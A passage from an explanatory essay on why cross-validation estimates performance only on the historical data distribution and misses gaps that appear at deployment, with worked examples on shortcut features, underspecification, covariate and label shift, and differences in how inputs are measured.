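# Why cross-validation misses biases that appear only at deployment, and which tests can find them

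## What cross-validation measures

Cross-validation is the standard way to estimate how well a predictive model will do on cases that weren't used to build it. A predictive model is a rule that uses a description of a case (its inputs) to guess something unknown about it (its label). For example, a hospital might use a model to predict from a blood test whether a patient will fall ill, and a mail program might use one to predict whether a message is spam. To build a model, people gather past cases with known labels (the historical data) and run a training procedure, which is a program that searches for the rule that best fits those cases. The model is deployed when people use it on new cases, in the setting and for the purpose its makers intended.

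People deciding whether to deploy a model often have only historical data. Cross-validation uses these data to give a good estimate of how the model will perform on new data from the same distribution. Problems arise when people treat this as an estimate of performance in deployment, where the distribution may differ.

### Overfitting and the k-fold procedure

Testing a model on the records that trained it overstates its performance, because a flexible training procedure fits chance features of those records along with the patterns that will recur. This is called overfitting. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a reporting guideline for clinical models, therefore calls on every study that develops a model to estimate how much overfitting has inflated its results.

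The simplest remedy is to set some records aside, train on the rest, and test on the part set aside. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, list the drawbacks: the test set may be small, the result can depend heavily on an arbitrary split, and researchers may be tempted to report only the splits that came out well. K-fold cross-validation gives every record one turn as a test case:

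1. Divide the n records at random into K groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a model on the other K − 1.
3. Run that model on the fold set aside and note its error on each case.
4. Repeat until every fold has had its turn, then average the n errors.

Take six patients with one blood reading each. A, B and D stayed well, with readings of 10, 14 and 25. C, E and F fell ill, with readings of 19, 32 and 40. Now compare two training procedures. The cut-off rule finds the average reading of the well and the average reading of the ill, and predicts illness for anyone above the midpoint. The nearest-patient rule gives a new patient the label of whichever training patient has the closest reading. With K = 3:

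| Patients set aside | Cut-off learned from the other four | Cut-off rule gets wrong | Nearest-patient rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | 22.2 | D | D |
| B, E | 23.5 | nobody | E |
| C, F | 24.2 | C | C |

The cut-off rule has a cross-validated error of 2 in 6. The nearest-patient rule has 3 in 6, no better than a coin. Score both on their own training data and the order reverses: the cut-off rule still gets C and D wrong, while the nearest-patient rule makes no mistakes at all, since each patient's closest match is that same patient. (Six patients settle nothing, of course, but the same reversal happens with six thousand.)

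After cross-validation, the analyst normally trains a final model on all the data, which here gives a cut-off of 23.3. The hospital will use this model, which is not one of the three in the table.

### Measures of performance

The number of mistakes alone leaves out a lot, so clinical studies mostly report other measures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model raises an alert for 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 who are well.

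- **Sensitivity** is the share of ill patients who get an alert: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of well patients who get none: 810 of 900, or 90%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alerts that are correct: 80 of 170, or 47%.

A doctor who sees an alert cares most about its positive predictive value. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023) remark in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* that doctors and patients will treat a positive result differently if this value is 20% than if it is 1%. The positive predictive value equals sπ / [sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)], where s is sensitivity, c is specificity and π is the share of patients who are ill, so it depends on how common the illness is as well as on the model.

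Unlike the other three measures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not need a threshold above which the model raises an alert. It is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six patients make nine pairs of one ill and one well person. The ill person has the higher reading in every pair except C and D, so the blood reading on its own has an AUROC of 8/9, or 0.89.

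A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so about 20% of the patients it puts at 20% risk should fall ill. Halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking of patients and the AUROC unchanged, but a calibrated model would then underestimate every risk by half. Studies report ranking more often than calibration, according to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), even though miscalibrated risks lead doctors to treat too much or too little.

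### Risk under two distributions

Write f for a model, X for the inputs, Y for the label, and ℓ(f(X), Y) for the loss, a number that measures how bad a guess is (1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, say). The risk of f is its expected loss over cases from some distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P.

A distribution P specifies which inputs occur, how often, and with which labels. A model's risk is always defined relative to some P. The historical data come from P_hist, and the data the model receives in deployment come from P_dep. The model's risks under these two distributions are R_hist and R_dep.

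Suppose the historical records are independent draws from P_hist, and let f_k be the model trained without fold k. A record in fold k had no influence on f_k. For that model it is simply a fresh draw from P_hist, and its expected loss is R_hist(f_k). Random splitting secures this, because the part set aside differs from the rest only by chance, as *Application of clinical prediction modeling in pediatric neurosurgery* points out. Averaging over folds, and over the samples that P_hist might have produced, gives

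E[CV] = E[R_hist(f_m)], with m = n(K − 1)/K,

where CV is the cross-validation estimate and f_m is a model trained on m records from P_hist. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, define the target in the same way, as the expected loss on a held-out unit when the model is fitted to m others from the same population. Their unit can also be a pair of cases, which brings in the AUROC.

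P_dep does not occur anywhere in this derivation. Changing K or repeating the splits will not bring it in, and it is provable that no cleverer use of the same records will either, unless the analyst adds assumptions. For the final model f, the difference between its error in deployment and the estimate splits into two parts:

R_dep(f) − CV = [R_dep(f) − R_hist(f)] + [R_hist(f) − CV].

The left-hand side is the deployment gap, measured in error, so a positive value means that the model does worse in deployment than cross-validation estimated. (For accuracy or AUROC, where higher is better, a negative value means this.) On the right-hand side, the first bracketed term is the effect of a change of population. The second is estimation error within a single population, which statisticians have studied closely.

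### The procedure and the model in hand

Even within P_hist, cross-validation does not always estimate the error of the model the analyst is about to use. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved this for ordinary least squares, which fits a linear formula by minimising the sum of squared errors. Their theorem covers data that follow a linear formula plus Gaussian noise of constant variance.

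The proof relies on the fact that, in this model, the fitted coefficients and the residuals (the differences between the labels and the fitted values) are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed. The true error of the fitted formula depends on the training labels only through the coefficients, and the cross-validation estimate depends on those labels only through the residuals, so the estimate is independent of the true error. Bates and colleagues point out that, for judging your own model, you therefore have no reason to prefer your own cross-validation estimate to one from a different data set with the same inputs and fresh labels.

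Cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population. Cai and colleagues show this in a simulation with 90 records and 10 inputs. Over 1,000 simulated data sets, the cross-validation estimates averaged 0.859 and the true errors of the fitted models averaged 0.851, but the estimate for a given data set was almost unrelated to the true error of the model fitted to it. (Most of the small difference between the averages arises because cross-validation trained on 80 records instead of 90.) Pan and colleagues describe cross-validation as evaluating a modelling strategy rather than one model. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* similarly states that internal validation checks the fitting process, not the model itself.

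When records vastly outnumber inputs, the average error and the error of the model in hand are too close for the difference to matter. The exact independence is also specific to least squares. In simulations of logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no labels, Bates and colleagues found a small correlation between the estimate and the model's own error. With a penalty on model complexity, the estimate did track the model's own error, though weakly.

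The usual confidence intervals for cross-validation are too narrow because they treat the n errors as independent. Each record is used to test one model and train the others, which correlates the errors and makes the estimated variance too small. In one simulation with 90 records and 1,000 inputs, intervals that should have excluded the true error 10% of the time excluded it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended rate. To correct this, Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside the first and needs roughly 1,000 times as many model fits.

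In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) looked for the same fault in 2,047 real data sets and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true AUROC only 55% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, because Roth estimated the true AUROC from a held-out half of each data set, and because a standard correction for having only five folds raised the coverage to 70%.

Every quantity in the theorem, and every interval, refers to a single distribution P, so none of them reflects a change of population. With ten million records instead of ninety, the estimation error for a model with a modest number of inputs would almost disappear, but the difference between R_dep and R_hist would stay exactly the same. A repaired interval is still an interval for risk under P_hist, and adding records narrows it around a value that may differ from R_dep.

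### What it does well, and how leakage spoils it

Cross-validation works very well within one population. It exposes overfitting, as it did with the nearest-patient rule, and it lets an analyst compare training procedures on the same held-out cases. An average over training sets is arguably the right measure for that comparison. K-fold also uses the records efficiently. O'Connell and Speiser prove that, because it tests every record equally often, its variance is to a first approximation the lowest possible for a given training size. This is not true of schemes that repeatedly draw test sets at random.

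Cross-validation can be unreliable for comparing two models that perform almost equally well. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) compared two almost identical versions of the lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets some coefficients to zero. Cross-validation gave valid confidence intervals for each version's error but badly misleading ones for the difference between them, and more data does not necessarily help.

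Cross-validation has all these merits only if there is no leakage, which occurs when information from the test cases, or the answer itself, slips into training. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected examples from across the sciences in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*. In one study of tissue images, researchers put different images of the same patient in the training and test sets. Another study predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included drugs for high blood pressure. By May 2024, the project's running list, published by Princeton University under the same title, had reached 648 affected papers in 30 fields.

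Some forms of leakage distort the score far more than others. Roth found that rescaling the inputs with the full data set before splitting, a standard textbook error, barely changed the AUROC. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores inflated it by about 0.04 on average. Modelers can avoid leakage by repeating every choice inside each fold, using only that fold's training records, or by fixing the choices beforehand. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a systematic review, found that only 25 of 110 cross-validated models met this standard.

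Kapoor and Narayanan also count a test set from the wrong distribution as leakage. This problem is better treated separately from leaked information, because an analyst who knows what information will be available at prediction time can find leaked information and remove it using only the historical data. Once it is removed, cross-validation gives a clean estimate of R_hist. Roth calls a mismatch between random folds and the boundary that deployment will cross "invisible" under the standard protocol, though splitting the records by site or period can reveal part of it.

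### Three ways for P_dep to differ from P_hist

Let Z stand for the case itself: the actual patient, journey or message, before anyone has measured or labelled it. Any distribution of inputs and labels then breaks down as

P(x, y) = Σ_z P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z).

The factor P(x | z) describes the measurement process, that is, how instruments, protocols and recording habits turn a case into inputs. Suppose someone trains a diet app on weights from a clinic, where people undress to be weighed, and then runs it on readings from bathroom scales, where they keep their shoes on. The recorded weights change even though the people are the same.

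P(z) is mainly a property of the setting, meaning the population, users, working practices, place and period in which the model operates. A program that learned journey times during the school term will go wrong in the holidays because the traffic is different, even though the roads and clocks are the same. The division between setting and measurement is not exact, since working practices also affect what gets measured. For example, a busy ward may order fewer tests.

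The labeller, which is the person, rule, record or program that assigns the answer, determines P(y | x, z). A spam filter trained on one office worker's junk folder will block newsletters that a colleague enjoys, because the two people can label identical messages differently.

Medical imaging has its own names for much of this. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) distinguishes, among others, acquisition shift, population shift and annotation shift, which correspond roughly to measurement process, setting and labeller. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing medical image models, traces acquisition shift to different scanners and imaging protocols, which alter resolution, contrast, the patient's position and the markings on the image. A model that moves to a new hospital may well meet new scanners, new patients and new radiologists all at once, and a fall in its AUROC will not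 by itself show which of them caused it.

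## Why historical data alone cannot reveal the gap

A short proof shows that no method using only the historical records, including cross-validation, can reveal the deployment gap unless the analyst adds assumptions.

### Two deployments behind the same records

Either of two deployments, A and B, could follow the same historical data. A model f has risk R_A in A and R_B in B. Let T be any estimate of f's deployment risk computed from the historical data, whether by cross-validation or another method.

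The historical records are draws from P_hist whichever deployment comes next, so T has the same distribution in A as in B. For any value that T takes,

|T − R_A| + |T − R_B| ≥ |R_A − R_B|,

because a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. At least one of the two errors on the left must therefore be half the right-hand side or more. The inequality survives averaging over all the data sets that P_hist might have produced, so in at least one of the two deployments the estimate also misses by at least half the difference on average.

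Assigning probabilities to A and B doesn't help, because the records are equally likely under both and so, by Bayes' rule, don't change the odds between them.

This argument does not prove that a large gap exists, and it applies only if both deployments are realistic possibilities. A hospital that is certain to end up in A can ignore B, but it will know this from something like a purchasing plan, not from its patient records.

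### A worked example with two scanners

Suppose a hospital has two scanners, one of which prints a small mark in the corner of every image it takes. Staff mostly use that scanner for patients who turn out to be ill, perhaps because it stands next to the ward for severe cases. Half of all patients are ill, and in the historical data the mark appears for 95% of ill patients and 5% of well patients. The images also show a true sign of the disease, which appears in 85% of ill patients and 15% of well patients. The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the historical data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

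One model predicts illness whenever it finds the mark, and another whenever it finds the sign. In deployment A, the hospital carries on as before. In deployment B, every patient goes through the scanner that prints no mark. The mark-based model then predicts that everyone is well, which is wrong for the half who are ill.

| | Historical accuracy | Accuracy in A (both scanners) | Accuracy in B (one scanner) |
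|---|---|---|---|
| Mark-based model | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Sign-based model | 85% | 85% | 85% |

An analyst who selects models by cross-validation will pick the mark-based model, which has a deployment gap of −45 points in B. The cross-validation estimate of its accuracy, 95%, is correct in A but 45 points too high in B. Any single estimate must be off by at least 22.5 points in one of the two deployments. An estimate of 72.5% has the smallest worst-case error, since it is off by 22.5 points in both.

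A model that uses both features has the same problem. Suppose the mark and the sign are independent among ill patients and among well ones. A mark multiplies the odds of illness by 19, and a sign multiplies them by 5.7. Because the mark always outweighs the sign, the most accurate yes-or-no rule for the historical data ignores the sign. A model that outputs risks does use the sign somewhat, and its historical AUROC is 0.98. On the single scanner, it assigns a risk of 23% to patients with the sign and 1% to patients without it, but the true risks are 85% and 15%. Its AUROC falls only to 0.85 because it still ranks patients with the sign above those without it, but at a threshold of 50% it never raises an alert.

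More records don't help either. With 1,000 cases, the usual 95% interval for the mark-based model's accuracy runs from about 93.6% to 96.4%. With 100,000 cases, it runs from about 94.9% to 95.1%, but the true accuracy in B is still 50%. Extra records also make choosing the wrong model more likely. With 100 cases, the sign-based model would come out ahead by luck about one time in a hundred, and with 1,000 this practically never happens.

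A shortcut can also reverse at deployment rather than disappear. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a simulation in which a shape predicts the label and a colour agrees with the label with probability p during training. In the shifted test, the colour agrees with probability 1 − p, so when p is above 0.5 it usually indicates the wrong label. As p rose from 0.5 to 0.98, ordinarily trained models relied increasingly on colour. Their training accuracy rose towards 99% and their shifted accuracy fell to 14%, far below chance, while a model that used only the shape stayed near 85% on both.

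### What unlabelled inputs add

Analysts can often get data beyond historical records. The hospital could collect images from the single scanner for a week, before anyone knows which patients are ill, and would notice at once that the mark was gone. Unlabeled inputs can therefore reveal that something has changed, but they generally can't reveal the model's accuracy.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this even for an analyst who knows P_hist and the frequency of each input in deployment exactly, and so faces no sampling error. The analyst does not know P_dep(y | x), the share of each label among deployment cases with input x. The theorem says that, if the model can be any model, the available information identifies its accuracy in deployment if and only if it also identifies P_dep(y | x).

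Anyone who knows how often each input occurs, and how often it has each label, can calculate any model's accuracy.

For the other direction, suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and two different functions, p(x) and q(x), are both possible values for the chance of label 1 given x. Now suppose a model answers 0 wherever p is larger than q and 1 wherever p is smaller. Wherever p and q differ, the model gives the label that is less likely under p than under q, so its chance of error is higher under p by |p(x) − q(x)|. Its overall error under p therefore exceeds its error under q by the average of |p(x) − q(x)| over the deployment inputs. The analyst has the same information in both cases, and so cannot calculate which error is the true one.

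(For one particular model, the differences between p and q might cancel out and leave its accuracy the same under both. But the analyst would need some reason to believe that they do.)

In the scanner example, 5% of historical patients without a mark were ill. On the single scanner, nobody has a mark and 50% are ill. The relation between inputs and labels has therefore changed, even though the disease and the labeller have not. Among unmarked patients in the historical records, 23% of those with the sign were ill, compared with 1% of those without it. If the analyst assumes the relation is unchanged and applies these rates to the new images, the estimated accuracy is 88% for the mark-based model and 61% for the sign-based one. The true figures are 50% and 85%, so the analyst picks the wrong model even after taking the new inputs into account.

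### Assumptions that would be enough

Either of two well-known assumptions lets an analyst determine deployment accuracy from historical data and unlabelled deployment inputs. Under covariate shift, the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and deployment brings no kind of input that the historical data lack. The analyst can then reweight the historical cases to match the new inputs. Under label shift, the proportions of ill and healthy people change, but the inputs within each group look the same as before. The analyst can then work out the new proportions from the new inputs, provided that the two groups look different enough to tell apart.

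These two assumptions can give different estimates of accuracy from the same data. Suppose the earlier model, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, bases its alerts on a single yes-or-no test. It raised 170 alerts per 1,000 patients before deployment and now raises 450. If this is label shift, illness has become more common and 500 patients in 1,000 must now be ill, since 80% of 500 plus 10% of 500 is 450. The model is then wrong about 150 of the 1,000. If it's covariate shift, an alert still has only a 47% chance of being correct, and the model is wrong about 251. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves, in which the two assumptions imply different errors for every possible model. So no single method of estimating accuracy can be right for every kind of shift.

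The analyst can only partly check which assumption holds, because both describe how inputs and labels are related in deployment, and the analyst has only the inputs. If those inputs are of familiar kinds, they are always consistent with covariate shift, because the historical label rates could still apply to them. They can sometimes rule out label shift. In the scanner example, any mixture of historical ill and well patients would have marks on between 5% and 95% of images, so label shift cannot explain a complete absence of marks. When the inputs fit both assumptions equally well, as the 450 alerts do, deciding between them requires deployment labels or outside knowledge of what caused the change.

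Methods that adapt a model to new inputs have the same limitation. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (Kouw and Loog, 2019) lists the conditions under which such methods have guarantees and concludes that every adaptive classifier fails on some problem. It also presents a standard bound on how much worse a model trained on historical data can do in deployment than the best available model. The bound sums a measure of how far the inputs differ, a term for sample size, and a multiple of the smallest total error that any single model could achieve on the historical and deployment populations together. Nobody can calculate that last term without deployment labels. Most of the bounds tabulated in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) contain some term that analysts cannot estimate.

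After proving that no method always works, Garg and colleagues proposed one that often does. It uses historical test cases to choose a confidence threshold, set so that the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. It then estimates the error rate in deployment as the share of new inputs below that threshold. Across several collections of shifted photographs, satellite images and product reviews, the estimate was usually within six percentage points of the true error rate. When the test images contained subtypes of objects that were missing from the training data, the estimate was off by an average of 7 to 18 points, depending on the data set. These results are useful, but a user cannot tell from the inputs which kind of shift has occurred.

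### Models with equal scores

In the scanner example, the shortcut predicts the disease better than the true sign does on historical data, so cross-validation selects the wrong model. If the mark's agreement with the disease fell from 95% to 85%, the two models would tie. On the single scanner, the shortcut model would still be 50% accurate and the true-sign model 85%, but the hospital's choice between them would depend on some accident of training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this condition underspecification, meaning that one training procedure can return many models that have equally good held-out scores but behave differently elsewhere.

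The simplest case D'Amour and colleagues give is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a patient stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. They found pairs of values that fitted the early counts identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

For larger models, they trained the same model many times and changed only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed, which sets things like the starting values of the model's parameters. They then compared how much the scores varied on held-out data and on stress tests, which are test sets that differ from the training data in some chosen way. If a mismatch between training and deployment were the only problem, all the copies should fail in the same way.

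They did not. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, had a held-out accuracy of 75.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, accuracy averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's held-out accuracy gave almost no clue to its accuracy on the corrupted images. (The spread did depend on the corruption: for changes in brightness it was only 0.3 points.)

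The same thing happened with a model closer to practical use, which detects diabetic eye disease. Ten copies of the model differed only in the starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUROCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth.

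The team built 1,000 genetic risk scores that predict eye pressure, each using a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health study. The rank correlation between their performance on British and on non-British participants was 0.135, so choosing the score that did best on British participants would have been little better than choosing one at random for non-British participants.

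The experiment on kidney injury used the hospital records of 703,782 patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models, five seeds for each of three network designs, and their held-out scores lay within about two points of each other on a 100-point measure. The stress test shifted the time of day in the records and deleted blood tests that have no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Scores fell and spread out, and two models that differed only in their seed were affected to very different degrees. In a preliminary check, a model trained without time stamps scored just as well on held-out data as the others, which suggests that the models never needed to rely on timing and that a shortcut may be removable without lowering the held-out score. But developers must first know that the timing of a test is a shortcut, and they can't learn this from the held-out score.

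These models date from 2020, and the numbers would be different today, but the logic of the experiment doesn't depend on them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) later formalized the idea by defining the degree of underspecification as the fraction of models in a class that have low error on training and validation data but disagree with one another almost everywhere on shifted data. Where such models exist, choosing among them requires an assumption beyond their validation scores.

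### When held-out scores do track performance elsewhere

There is good evidence that, in practice, the model with the better held-out score usually does better elsewhere too. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted accuracy before a shift against accuracy after it for many models. The points lay close to a line on several tasks, including recognising everyday objects, classifying satellite images and identifying animals in wildlife photographs. The pattern held across model designs, training settings and amounts of training data, but the correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for a set of tissue slides from different hospitals. Where the points lie close to a line, an analyst can fit the line to some models and use it to predict another model's accuracy after the shift from its held-out accuracy, as *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes.

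The scanner example shows when to expect such a line. Suppose each model in a collection predicts from the mark for a random share w of patients and from the sign for the rest. When it uses the sign, it is right for a share q of patients. Its accuracy is then 0.95w + q(1 − w) on the historical data and 0.50w + q(1 − w) on the single scanner.

If the models differ only in q, meaning how well they read the sign, the two accuracies rise by the same amount as q increases. If all have q = 0.85 and differ only in w, historical accuracy is 0.85 + 0.10w and deployment accuracy is 0.85 − 0.35w. Each one-point gain in historical accuracy then comes with a 3.5-point drop in deployment accuracy.

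So a rising line appears when the models differ mainly in skills that help in both populations. This is probably why Miller and colleagues and D'Amour and colleagues could both be right. Miller's collection mixed strong and weak models, while each of D'Amour's collections contained copies of almost equal skill, which differed in little except habits picked up by chance.

Even a perfect rising line gives only a ranking. In the first case above, deployment accuracy is 0.45w lower than historical accuracy, and the historical data do not show how large that drop will be. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) gives a real example from language models. On a task of working out which name completes a sentence, accuracy was 98% under the original conditions, 83% when the language changed, and 71% when the researchers reworded the sentence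 templates. The starting score was the same both times, so it could not have predicted both results.

The correlation can also reverse, and an average can hide this. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds to thousands of models on each of several standard tasks. They recorded which shifted test cases each model got right, then searched for subsets on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on images from a new hospital system was 0.86 across the whole test set. On a subset of 55,000 images, more than three-quarters of the total, it was −0.60.

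| Shifted test set | Test cases | Largest subset with a clearly negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments, different demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Tissue slides from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles of picture | 3,929 | 250 |

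A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the existence of these subsets alone proves little. The result is more convincing because Salaudeen and colleagues tested the correlations on models that had played no part in the search, and because random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified images showed a weak correlation rather than a negative one, so the subsets are not simply collections of hard cases. In the chest X-rays, models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining. A clinic that mainly sees such patients might do best to avoid the top-ranked model. The size of the effect varies a lot, though, and for sketches it involved only 6% of the test set.

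Researchers also dispute what the standard tests measure. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these tests leave out the kind of shift that would penalise a shortcut. By their analysis, a test that does penalise shortcuts should not produce a strong positive correlation. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives a theoretical condition for such a test: the shortcut's relation to the label must reverse or become much weaker, as it does on the single scanner. If this is right, the many strong correlations in the literature are weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless. Even so, only measurements from real deployments can show whether harmful shifts are common there.

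Methods for predicting accuracy from unlabelled inputs sometimes work better than their theory can explain. One of them trains several models and uses the rate at which they agree on new inputs as an estimate of their accuracy. The original justification requires the models, taken together, to be calibrated. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that calibration broke down on two shifted image sets, yet the method still ranked models almost perfectly, with rank correlations of 0.93 and, on the set with the worse calibration, 0.98. These results make the method worth taking seriously, but nobody has shown which condition makes it work, so a user can't tell in advance whether a new deployment meets it. The lines have the same problem. To confirm that one holds in a given deployment, an analyst needs labelled cases from that deployment, which could be used to measure the model's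 accuracy directly.

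## When inputs are measured differently

A change in measurement is the easiest source of a deployment gap to isolate, because researchers can measure the same people twice. If users of the diet app described earlier weigh themselves in shoes, every input rises by about a kilogram, and the outputs change even though the app's formula and the users' bodies stay the same.

*The impact of epidemiologic methods on findings in studies of causal effects* (Luijken, 2022) lists less obvious cases. Guidelines on bone scans are based on standardised measurements of height, while clinics often ask patients how tall they are. Researchers average several blood pressure readings taken under controlled conditions, but doctors short of time depart from this protocol. "Hypertension" can mean a reading of at least 140/90 in one data set and a prescription for blood pressure drugs in another.

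### Offset, scale and noise

Let X be the value that the historical process records for a person, and W the value that the deployment process records for the same person. A simple model of the difference is

W = a + bX + noise,

where a is an offset, b is a scale, and the noise averages zero and has nothing to do with X. Shoes change a. If heavier people understate their weight by more, b is below 1. A cheap scale that gives a different answer each time adds noise.

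Suppose X is standard normal (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) and the model raises an alert when the reading exceeds 1. With the historical process, 15.9% of people trigger an alert. If the new process adds 0.5 to every reading, everyone with X above 0.5 triggers one. That is 30.9% of people, so the number of alerts nearly doubles without any change in people's health.

The offset adds the same amount to every reading, so the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but calibration gets worse. Suppose the odds of illness are 4 to the power X, and the model has learned this correctly. An offset of 0.5 doubles the predicted odds for every patient, so a patient with a true risk of 20% gets a prediction of 33%.

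A change of scale makes predictions too extreme or too moderate. With b = 2, the model turns a true risk of 80% into 94% and a true risk of 20% into 6%. With b = 0.5, it gives 67% and 33%. The ranking of patients stays the same if the model has only this one input and there is no noise. In a model with several inputs, a new scale also changes this input's weight relative to the others, which can change the ranking.

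Noise does damage the ranking. If its variance is half that of X, the readings have variance 1.5, and their correlation with anything else is multiplied by 1/√1.5, or 0.82, so a correlation of 0.60 falls to 0.49. Calibration also gets worse, because high readings are now partly due to noise. People with a reading of 1.5 have a true value of 1 on average. The model predicts a risk of 89% for them, but only about 77% are ill. Noise also raises the share of people who trigger an alert from 15.9% to 20.7%, although the average reading hasn't changed.

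The offset could instead affect only one of two equally sized groups that have the same spread of X and the same risk of illness at each value of X. In the historical data, each group has an alert rate of 15.9%, and an audit by group would show that the model is equally accurate and equally well calibrated in both. If a new instrument then reads 0.5 too high for the second group, that group's alert rate rises to 30.9% and its predicted odds double, while nothing changes for the first group. If the instrument reads 0.5 too low instead, the second group's alert rate falls to 6.7%, and 58% of the people in it who should trigger an alert don't. No audit of the historical records could have found either bias, because none of those records came from the new instrument.

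### Simulated and real changes of measurement

Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) applied this measurement model in 432 simulated scenarios in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They use "predictor measurement heterogeneity" to mean differences between settings in how inputs (predictors) are measured. In each scenario, they fitted a logistic regression to 2,000 simulated patients and tested it on 2,000 more from the same population, repeating this 10,000 times. All readings contained some noise. The test readings could differ from the training readings in the amount of noise, in scale (half or double) or by an offset of 0.25.

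The calibration slope in the results below comes from regressing actual outcomes on the predicted log odds. A slope of 1 is ideal, a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough.

| Test readings compared with training readings | AUROC on training data | AUROC in the test | Calibration slope in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same process | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
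| Offset of 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Half the scale | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Noisier | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| More precise | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.11 |

These are averages for models with a single input. The offset made the models consistently overestimate risk, which the slope does not measure. Halving the scale lowered the AUROC because it shrank the signal but not the noise.

Calibration suffered only when the training and test readings differed in how noisy they were. When they were equally noisy, the slope was 1, because the fitted coefficients already allowed for the noise. The last row of the table shows that even a switch to better instruments can harm calibration. The model ranked patients better with the more precise readings, but its predictions were far too close to the average risk. A hospital that upgrades its equipment may therefore have to recalibrate its models. Very careful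 measurement in a research data set can also be a disadvantage, and Luijken advises developers to train on measurements like those the clinic will use.

*Changing predictor measurement procedures affected the performance of prediction models* (Luijken, Wynants and colleagues, 2020) looked for the same effects in real patients. The study used three data sets in which some inputs had been measured in two ways, giving nine pairs of measurements. For each pair, the researchers trained a model on one version and tested it on the other in the same patients, so that only the measurement differed.

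One of the models predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, partly from the diameter of its solid part, capped at 50 mm. If users forget the cap, the predicted risks are too high and the calibration slope falls to 0.71, while the AUROC drops by less than 0.01. Internal validation can't detect this error because the training and test diameters are either both capped or both uncapped, and the AUROC is 0.94 in each case. Other changes, such as using a tumour's average diameter instead of its maximum, made hardly any difference.

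Across all nine pairs, the calibration slope ranged from 0.50 to 1.67 and the AUROC changed by up to 0.08 in either direction. Those extremes all come from a switch between blood and urine samples in a data set of only 75 patients, so they are very uncertain. In the two large data sets, the AUROC changed by less than 0.01 and the slope stayed between 0.71 and 1.08. Changing one of several inputs seems to do moderate damage, mostly to calibration, though Luijken and colleagues expect larger effects when several inputs change at once. A slope below 1 is also the usual sign of overfitting, so an analyst who finds one at a new hospital can easily mistake a change in measurement for overfitting. Penalising complexity, a standard remedy for overfitting, did not help here.

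### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much of each the tissue absorbs. In an experiment on live pigs, *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* found that skin pigment makes the red-light signal respond less to changes in oxygen. In the measurement model, the scale b shrinks, so low oxygen looks closer to normal than it is.

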